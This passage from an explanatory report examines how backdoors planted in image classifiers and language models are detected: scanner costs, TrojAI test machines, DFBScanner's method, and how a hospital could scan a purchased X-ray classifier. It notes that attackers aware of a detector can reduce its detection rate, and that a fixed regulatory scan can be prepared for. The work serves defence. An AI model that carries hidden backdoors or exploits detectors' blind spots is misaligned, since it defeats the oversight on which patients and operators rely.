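Part of BAN's speed advantage over BTI-DBF may come from using less data, since BAN used 1% of the training set for detection and BTI-DBF uses 5% by default. BAN took only about 129 seconds on TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet and ImageNet200 both have 200 labels, so the number of labels does not explain why BAN took longer on ImageNet200. BAN used 2.6 times as many images there, and each image has 12 times as many pixels.

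The type of network can affect scan time as much as the number of labels. On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE took 298 seconds to scan a ResNet18 model but 6,054 seconds to scan a deeper DenseNet121 model, which BAN scanned in 134 seconds. On ImageNet200, FeatureRE needed more than two hours for a single label, so Xu and colleagues estimate that a full scan would take over 400 hours. Their computer had four GPUs with 48 GB of memory and four with 24 GB, but they don't specify how many each scan used.

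### Vocabulary, prompts and model size

For language models, the computation BAIT requires depends on the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of labels, because it tries every token as the start of a planted response. With 128,000 tokens and 20 prompts, it must make 2.56 million predictions before extending any of the responses.

Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. A data-centre GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would make the first 2.56 million predictions in about seven minutes if the program processes each prompt once and stores the results. If it reprocessed a 50-token prompt every time, these predictions would take almost six hours. Extending every answer to 20 tokens would take 2.3 hours with stored results, but BAIT abandons many answers early. These estimates leave out BAIT's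 extra look-ahead steps.

Actual runs can take much longer. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed 24 hours per run when they compared their scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan*. One of these two methods failed to finish on the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. The unfinished method was probably BAIT, since they describe *ICLScan* as efficient and note that BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary.

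If BAIT scanned a model through a paid online service using 50-token prompts, its first step alone would send 128 million tokens, unless the service let customers reuse stored prompts.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the company's scanner computationally efficient because it runs the model without computing gradients or training anything. But neither the article nor the research paper gives the scanner's running time, hardware or price.

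The number of tokens a scan needs depends on the kind of backdoor. After the initial 510 outputs, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For a backdoor that produces a fixed response, its settings allow up to 32 tokens for each of 24 questions per candidate, or up to 7,680 tokens in total. For one that produces insecure code, they allow up to 512 tokens for each of 20 prompts per candidate, or up to 102,400 in total.

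Other methods for language models need more data. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a trigger search that requires a small set of clean prompts for every response an attacker might have planted. This is manageable for a classifier that answers "positive" or "negative", but not for a model that writes clinical notes, which has too many possible responses.

### Memory and TrojAI's test machines

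A scan is fast only if the model fits in the GPU's memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and one with 70 billion takes up 140 GB, not counting activations. Gradient methods need more memory because they store activations from many layers until they have computed the gradients.

Reese and colleagues report that each detector in TrojAI ran on a virtual machine with 10 processor cores, 128 GB of main memory, a 4 TB drive and one Nvidia V100 GPU with 32 GB of memory. The programme later replaced its six V100s with four A100s, which have 40 GB each. Four virtual machines ran the official tests, and two others ran short tests for debugging.

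The programme's models averaged 145 MB in the September 2022 image round, while the language models of April 2024 averaged 12.7 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest model, which has 9 billion parameters, would fit on one of these GPUs, but those of a 70-billion-parameter model would not. The description of the test machines includes a short timeout for debugging runs but no time limit per model.

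### A scan that takes one millisecond

DFBScanner is fast because it reads only the final layer's weights and biases, without running the model. This layer converts the network's features into a score for each class. Poisoned training raises the target label's score above the others whenever the trigger is present, which often leaves that label with unusual weights or an unusual bias, though the pattern varies between attacks and types of network.

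The scanner works as follows:

1. Calculate statistics for each class, such as its average weight, the length of its weight vector and its bias. Yu and colleagues defined 62 of these and selected the most useful ones for each type of network and dataset.
2. Average the selected statistics into one score per class.
3. Compare the resulting list of scores with the average list from clean models, using cosine similarity.
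4. If the similarity is below a threshold, flag the model and name the class with the highest score as the target label.

The true-positive rate of 97.17% and false-positive rate of 0.95% in the abstract come from the smaller of two tests. In the larger test, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the true-positive rate was nearly the same, but the false-positive rate was 4.19%. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the scanner found only 66% of the backdoored models. Attackers who knew how it worked could lower its detection rate to as little as 2.5%.

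All of these models had more than two labels, and some of the statistics would be useless for a model with only two. For example, the scanner measures how many standard deviations each class lies from the average of all classes. With two classes, one always lies one standard deviation above the average and the other one standard deviation below, however small or large the difference between them.

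Loading a model takes longer than scanning it. Reading a 100 MB model from a drive at 500 MB per second takes 0.2 seconds, about 200 times as long as the scan. A website that hosts 10,000 such models could load them all in 33 minutes and scan them in about ten seconds. Neural Cleanse takes 6.4 minutes per model, so it would need 44 days to scan the same models on one machine.

### The models behind the detector

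The one-millisecond figure also excludes preparation time. To choose the statistics and thresholds, Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models across 18 combinations of network type and dataset, an average of 57 models per combination.

A hospital that wanted the same preparation for its X-ray classifier would have to train about 57 similar models, most of them with backdoors. If each took ten hours, the training would take one GPU 24 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this would cost $1,140, compared with $56 for the 28-hour trigger search on a 1,000-label model. None of the papers reporting these running times gives a price for a scan.

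The hospital would also need suitable training images and someone who could plant realistic backdoors. In TrojAI, the test teams did this work for the detector developers, publishing 1,656 training models for the March 2021 text round alone.

A collection of similar models can replace this preparation. Yu and colleagues mixed one to three backdoored models into groups of clean models with the same network type and dataset, then looked for outliers. On each dataset, the scanner found at least 11 of every 12 backdoored models and flagged at most one of 126 clean ones. But each group contained 11 to 25 clean models. A website that hosts models might have that many similar ones, but a hospital with one purchased classifier would not.

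### Clean data and people's time

Some methods need no additional models but do need clean examples, which someone may have to check. The table gives the amounts used in published tests.

| Method | Clean data | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1% of the training set in tests by Xu and colleagues | None |
| ABS | One image per label | None |
| Transferability test | 20 images per class | None |
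| BAN | Images equal to 1% of the training set | None |
| MM-BD | None | None, except with two labels |
| DFBScanner | None | 57 per combination, on average |
| BAIT | 20 prompts | None in its basic form |
| Microsoft's scanner | 27 general questions or 20 coding prompts | None |
| Activation matching | About 10,000 prompts | One clean model, which the inspector trains further |

For a classifier trained on 112,120 X-rays, 1% of the training set is 1,121 images. A radiologist who needs one minute to confirm each label would take almost 19 hours, far longer than BAN's measured scans. The 40 images for the transferability test would take 40 minutes. Prompts for language models are easier to prepare because most methods for scanning these models don't need the correct answers.

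People also have to spend time choosing settings, fixing software problems and investigating alarms. Xu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and Microsoft do not report how many hours this takes.

### Scanning again after an update

A clean result applies only to the weights that the inspector scanned. If the vendor updates the classifier every month, the hospital needs 12 scans a year. At 2.2 hours per scan, the transferability test would take about 26 hours of computing a year. The hospital could reuse its 40 images as long as they still resembled its current X-rays.

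Repeated scans also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 4.19% of clean models and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 scans is 40%. Successive versions of a model share much of what they learned, so the errors are probably not independent. A harmless quirk might cause an alarm every month, and someone would have to check each time whether the cause was still the same.

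DFBScanner's thresholds depend on the type of network and the dataset, so if the vendor switches to a different type of network in an update, the hospital may have to repeat the preparation and train another 57 models.

Fast scans can also be useful between updates, because an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model already in use by changing individual bits of its stored weights. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 40 models with backdoors of this kind and 20 clean models. It detected all 40 and flagged none of the clean ones, taking 0.22 milliseconds per model on average. A hospital could run such a check every hour using almost no computing time, once it had the reference models to set the thresholds.

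## What hospital IT teams would have to know and do

Even a fast scan needs people who can obtain the model, run the detector and decide how to respond. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that many health-care institutions lack this expertise. Their paper is a useful guide to what could go wrong in a hospital, but several of its best-known claims are estimates.

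### Measurements and estimates

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attacks. In one, a hospital employee adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to the archive that supplies retraining data for a pneumonia classifier. The retrained classifier misses pneumonia in one group of patients. The team had medium confidence in five scenarios and low confidence in three. None received a high rating, which required direct support from health-care studies.

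| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned examples can plant a backdoor that usually works at least 60% of the time | Other teams' laboratory experiments, mostly on general text and image collections |
| Discovery commonly takes 6 to 12 months and may take years | The authors' estimate |
| One compromised vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions | The authors' estimate |
| Many institutions lack the expertise for the proposed defences | Stated without a survey or other source |

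The estimated delays range from 3–6 months for a scheduling system to 3–5 years for organ allocation. The preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), says in a footnote that the team inferred these delays from studies of monitoring after deployment and that no direct measurement is available. Yet the journal version lists 6–12 months in a summary of "empirical findings", and Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, repeats the figure as fact. The estimates also assume discovery through routine monitoring or studies of patient outcomes, so they don't indicate how quickly a scan would find a backdoor.

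The claim about missing expertise is plausible, but the paper doesn't show how many hospitals have suitable staff. It also gives little help in choosing a detector. The preprint lists "model forensics and activation analysis" among the defences the team assessed, but neither version reports a detection rate for them in its main text.

Abtahi and colleagues recommend checking incoming data and using spectral signatures to deal with the poisoned image archive. These methods suit whoever retrains the classifier, but the buyer of a finished model seldom has the training images needed to use them. For a model poisoned at the vendor, they recommend tracking the model's origin and testing it adversarially at deployment, but they don't describe a test that a hospital could run.

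### One scan of a bought X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital has bought a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "normal". Neural Cleanse cannot flag a model with only two labels, so the hospital chooses the transferability test by Xiang and colleagues. To run it, the IT team needs the model's weights and 20 clean X-rays per class.

The hospital needs the model file, which contains the weights, and the code that prepares images for the model. Vendors may supply a model inside a locked device or as an online service, so the contract has to provide for access to both the file and the code. Security staff can check that the file matches the version in clinical use by comparing checksums, as they do for other software. A machine-learning engineer has to check that the file can be used to compute gradients, because developers often convert finished models to a faster format that only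 produces outputs.

To collect clean images for the test, the imaging-informatics staff who run the hospital's X-ray archive export X-rays and remove the patients' names. A radiologist confirms the diagnoses. The hospital needs to start with more than 40 images because the test looks for changes that flip a correct answer, so it cannot use X-rays that the model already misclassifies.

The backdoor scan must prepare images exactly as the clinical system does. An X-ray file may store brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, while the model takes values from 0 to 1. A pixel with a value of 1,000 should become 0.24. If the engineer divides by 255 instead, which is the usual step for photographs, the pixel becomes 3.9 and the scan tests the model on images it would never receive in clinical use. Running a few X-rays through both the scan and the clinical system and comparing the outputs would reveal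 the mistake.

Model files in some formats can run hidden code when opened, so security staff should provide a computer without access to the hospital network. The engineer connects the test to the vendor's model and runs both versions of the test, one for backdoors triggered by patches and one for backdoors triggered by faint changes. The computation takes hours, but adapting research code to an unfamiliar model may take much longer.

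Xiang and colleagues did not check the transferability test's threshold of ½ on medical images, so the engineer should first try the test on a few X-ray classifiers trained on trusted data, and on one with a deliberately planted backdoor. If the clean classifiers score 0.6, the hospital cannot use ½. The team should write down its threshold before it scans the vendor's model, so that nobody can adjust it to get a convenient answer.

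Suppose the test raises an alarm, with a score of 0.7 for changes that turn "pneumonia" into "normal". In the published tests, the two versions together wrongly flagged up to 9.7% of clean models. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 models has a planted backdoor, about 1% of such alarms would be correct. The engineer therefore repeats the test with new X-rays, takes the change that altered the diagnosis on the most images, and applies it to several hundred other pneumonia cases.

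A radiologist then looks at the change. If it makes cloudy lungs look clear, the model may be responding to ordinary signs of health. A small mark in the corner is not a sign of health, but it could resemble a label or an artefact from one of the hospital's scanners, so imaging-informatics staff can search the archive for similar marks.

IT staff can switch the classifier off, but a clinical leader should decide whether to do so, because withdrawing it can also harm patients. If the hospital uses the classifier to move urgent cases to the front of the queue, those patients may wait longer without it. Radiologists could read every X-ray without seeing the model's answer while the investigation continues, and the hospital should plan for this in advance. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, refers hospitals to existing guidance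 on downtime procedures.

The hospital may also have to review earlier patients' X-rays. In 90 days, the classifier would have processed 18,000 images. If it labelled 80% of them "normal" and no radiologist had read those independently, someone would have to check 14,400 images, which would take 240 hours at one minute each. Searching the images for the suspicious mark first would show which ones to check most urgently.

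**Informing the vendor.** The vendor needs the model's version and checksum, the scan's code and settings, the suspicious change, and some examples without patient names. It can use these to repeat the scan and search its training data. The hospital should keep its own copy of the model and the evidence, since an update might overwrite them. Abtahi and colleagues warn that vendors have reputational and legal reasons to deny or conceal a compromise.

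The table shows who would usually have the skills for each step. Job descriptions vary between hospitals.

| Step | Main skills | Staff who usually have them |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Negotiating access, checking file versions | Purchasing, legal and security |
| Collect clean images | Exporting X-rays, confirming diagnoses | Imaging informatics and radiology |
| Run the test | Programming neural networks, isolating the computer | Machine learning and security |
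| Set the threshold | Statistics, training comparison models | Machine learning |
| Interpret an alarm | Testing patterns, recognising normal anatomy and scanner marks | Machine learning, radiology and imaging informatics |
| Withdraw the model | Incident response, clinical judgement | Security and clinical leadership |
| Inform the vendor | Preserving evidence, protecting patient data | Security and legal |

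The middle three steps require machine-learning staff, and a hospital that buys all its models may have none. Its existing teams could still do much of the other work. Abtahi and colleagues recommend regular training suited to each role, and in hospitals that buy commercial models, they recommend that the training put more emphasis on evaluating vendors. They also suggest exercises in which a security team simulates a poisoning attack. For the X-ray classifier, such an exercise could show whether staff know who is allowed to switch the model off at night.

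### What packaged tools leave to the user

Tamang's aegis-scan is free and installs with one command. It requires the full training set as well as the weights, so it does not solve the problem for a hospital that buys its model. It would be more useful to a hospital that trains its own image classifier.

The user would still need some knowledge of neural networks. The tool reads activations from a layer it looks up by name ("layer3" in Tamang's experiments), and other networks may use different names. Tamang also had to replace one numerical routine because it ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, even though the computer had plenty free. The program stores 8,192 activations for each 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. With the same network and 224×224-pixel X-rays, it would store 401,408 per image, or about 8 GB for 5,000 images at four bytes per activation.

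The tool's report uses terms that security staff may already know. It links the result to numbered attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and to a security measure in NIST's risk framework. A hospital could therefore file the result with its other security findings.

The headline of Tamang's example report gives an AUROC of 1.000 and a 100% detection rate for poisoned images when the detector flags exactly as many images as were poisoned. Tamang could calculate both figures because the program had planted the poison itself. A hospital checking a real training set would not know which images were poisoned, or how many. It would get suspicion scores and a list of flagged images, and would have to decide whether they meant anything.

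Tamang describes usability by health-care security teams as a design goal but reports no user study. A simple study could give security staff several scan results, some from clean models, and record whether they choose the right response. An accurate detector is of little use if staff withdraw a clean model because of a few flagged images, or take an empty list of flagged images as proof that a model is safe.

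IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, includes activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse, but none of these three suits the pneumonia classifier the hospital bought. With the library, an engineer doesn't have to program each method from scratch, but someone still has to know which methods fit the model.

### Evidence from medical models

Radiologists could help detect backdoors if they saw heat maps like those of Nwadike and colleagues, which shifted to the trigger on marked chest X-rays. A radiologist who saw such a map beside the model's answer might ask why a corner of the image mattered.

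This demonstration used images with a known trigger. It does not measure how often radiologists would notice the shift in routine work, or how often the maps of clean X-rays would look suspicious. The method also needs a trigger with a definite location. If a backdoor responded to a patient's demographic group, as in Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, the map might still centre on the lungs.

Nikulins et al. extend the study of triggers and explanation methods to brain scans and skin images, poisoning 10% of the training data. Tamang also cites earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models for skin lesions, kidney tumours and images from inside the digestive tract. They designed their trigger to get past existing defences, so a defence that works well against a bright square may not work against theirs.

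There is little evidence on detection rates in medical models. Tamang tested only on very small X-ray images, and Nusrat and Nusrat's audit of radiotherapy networks included only three hidden triggers. Neither study measures how often a backdoor scan finds a backdoor in a finished, full-size X-ray classifier.

X-rays differ from photographs in two ways that could cause false alarms in a backdoor detector. They all show similar anatomy, so an image change that alters the prediction for one patient may do the same for many others even in a clean model, which would raise the transferability score. They also carry labels and scanner marks that a network can learn to rely on. A convincing test would need dozens of clean and backdoored X-ray classifiers, trained on data from different hospitals, without the detector's developers knowing which ones are backdoored.

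### Comparing the answers of several models

A hospital without access to the weights can still compare the classifier's outputs with those of other models. Abtahi and colleagues propose doing this with MEDLEY, a framework that two of them had helped develop. Several models classify the same X-ray, and staff see where the outputs differ instead of only the majority result. For the pneumonia classifier, the group would include the current version, the two previous versions and models from other vendors.

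Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. The hospital would therefore measure its usual rate of disagreement first, then look for sudden increases, especially in one group of patients.

Suppose the classifier and the other models normally disagree on 5% of the hospital's 200 daily X-rays, or ten a day. One patient group accounts for 20 of those X-rays and usually one disagreement. A backdoor then makes the classifier miss all four pneumonia cases in this group each day, while the other models detect them. Disagreements in the group rise to nearly five a day, which staff could notice within a week.

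A rare trigger would be much harder to spot from the disagreement rate. If one marked X-ray arrives every 50 days, it adds one disagreement to about 500 ordinary ones, which barely changes the rate. Staff would catch the error only if they reviewed every disagreement, and they might still treat it as an ordinary mistake. Even then, the review could prevent harm to that patient.

Comparing a model with its earlier versions or with other vendors' models won't reveal a backdoor that they all share. Earlier versions may already contain it, and different vendors may have built on the same poisoned base model or data. An older version can also disagree with the current one because the vendor has improved the model. Abtahi and colleagues consider it a sign of a weakness when one vendor's model disagrees with all the others, but that model could also be the only one that is right.

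Nobody has yet shown that MEDLEY detects poisoning in a hospital. Abtahi and colleagues label all their configurations unvalidated and have not assessed how much computing they need or how many alerts they produce. They argue that trained clinicians would reduce false positives but do not test this. A hospital would also have to buy or license several classifiers and give radiologists time to investigate.

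The paper also suggests using models whose outputs staff can check against medical rules. One dental system converts a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements, so an anatomically impossible value would stand out. Staff can't check a pneumonia classifier this way, because "normal" is always a possible answer.

### Who could do the scanning

The hospital has the strongest reason to find a backdoor. It can test the exact version of the network its patients depend on, using X-rays from its own scanners, and could repeat the test after every update. A large teaching hospital with an AI research group might do this well. A small hospital would have to hire or train an engineer for work that might take only a few weeks a year.

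Hospitals that develop models in-house would still need to scan them. Abtahi and colleagues point out that an employee can poison a hospital's own training data as easily as a vendor's, and that in-house developers often start from an outside base model. The hospital would at least have the training images to inspect.

The vendor is better equipped than the hospital to check for backdoors. It has the weights, the training data, earlier versions and engineers who know the network. It can scan a model once for all its customers and retrain it without suspicious images. But the attacker may be one of the vendor's employees, and a vendor may be slow to announce a problem that could cost it sales. A hospital that receives only a certificate marked "passed" cannot tell whether the vendor used a suitable test. A useful report would name the test method and the model's version, and give the method's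 true-positive and false-positive rates on comparable X-ray models.

A shared laboratory could give the hospital independent expertise without the hospital having to hire experts. Vendors might also be more willing to show their weights to one laboratory under a confidentiality agreement than to hundreds of customers. If an engineer needs three months to prepare a detector for one type of X-ray model, 100 hospitals working separately would need 25 years of labour in total to do what the laboratory could do in three months. The laboratory could also compare models from several vendors and notice when an alarm at one hospital matched alarms elsewhere.

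The laboratory would need stable funding and permission to use patients' X-rays. Abtahi and colleagues say that privacy law in the US and the EU makes this kind of security analysis harder in practice, but not impossible. The hospital's lawyers would have to approve the transfer of the images, and staff would need to remove identifying details from them.

Hospitals are already cooperating on related problems. In August, the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (2026) announced a cybersecurity group of nearly 100 members, with security leaders from Duke Health, Johns Hopkins and other health systems on its leadership council. The group plans to publish playbooks at the end of 2026, as well as a risk assessment tool. Its main concern is the use of advanced AI in cyberattacks and defence, but it could provide the contacts and some of the organisation for a laboratory that scans purchased classifiers.

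A regulator could require vendors to submit weights, training records and scan results that a single customer might never get, before they sell a medical model. It could also run hidden tests, as NIST did for TrojAI, to check whether the vendors' detectors work. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests of resistance to poisoning before approval and to monitor for poisoning afterwards. But if the regulator required one fixed scan, attackers could prepare for it, and vendors might stop looking for backdoors it does not cover.

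When a hospital buys an X-ray classifier, the most practical arrangement is probably for the vendor to scan the training data and every new version of the model, and for a shared laboratory to repeat the model scan independently. The hospital would supply representative X-rays, confirm which version it runs and handle any alarm. This division uses the access and skills each organisation already has, but it works only if contracts let the laboratory see the weights.

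### Contracts, guidance and law

Two US guides from 2026 can help hospitals organise this work, one on AI from outside vendors and the other on the hospital's own oversight of AI. Both come from the cybersecurity working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an advisory body of more than 480 health-care organisations.

According to TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk*, HSCC's vendor guide warns that hospitals can see little of the AI components in a product and often face one-sided contracts. It recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, validating models and planning incident response with vendors. It also provides contract language on data ownership, AI training and performance standards.

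Such clauses are a good start, but an agreed accuracy level does not protect against a backdoor. For a scan, the hospital would also want the contract to require:

- access to the weights and image-preparation code, for the hospital or an independent laboratory
- a checksum and notice for every new version, and the right to keep using the old one while a scan is under way
- a report on the vendor's own scans, including their error rates
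- storage of the training data, their sources and the records needed to trace an error
- a deadline for responding to an alarm, and help with reviewing affected patients

The best time to ask for these terms is before the purchase, when the hospital can still choose another product. A small hospital may have little bargaining power on its own, which is another reason to negotiate through a group.

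The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announced the second guide on June 1. It covers how to identify and reduce AI-specific risks, among which the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) lists data poisoning. According to TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance*, the 87-page guide covers purchasing, incident response and the retirement of AI systems. It recommends a committee of physicians, IT and security staff, lawyers, patient advocates and the leaders of AI programmes. That committee could decide in advance who interprets an alarm and who may withdraw the X-ray classifier.

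According to Tamang, US Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to make cybersecurity tools and services easier to obtain for operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals. It also raises the question of whether federal grants could support advanced AI vulnerability detection. But the order does not mention data poisoning or model manipulation, so a hospital should not assume that this support would pay for a backdoor scan.

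ASPR presents the order as part of a wider effort to protect the health sector and still puts the fundamentals first: multi-factor authentication, an inventory of systems, prompt software updates and a plan for incidents. These measures also help against backdoors. Strong access controls make it harder to replace a model file, and a hospital without an inventory may not know which departments use a compromised classifier.

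Rules for device manufacturers influence what vendors test before a sale. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, focuses on changes in performance rather than resistance to attack. They base this on documents about medical software and planned updates, and do not cite the agency's separate guidance on device cybersecurity. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that includes data poisoning among the threats to consider but does not prescribe a particular backdoor scan.

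Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. This duty falls mainly on the vendor. Abtahi and colleagues write that the act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices, though Article 15 comes closer than that suggests. The article doesn't specify a test or a detection rate, so a hospital that wants to know what a vendor's scan can find still has to ask.
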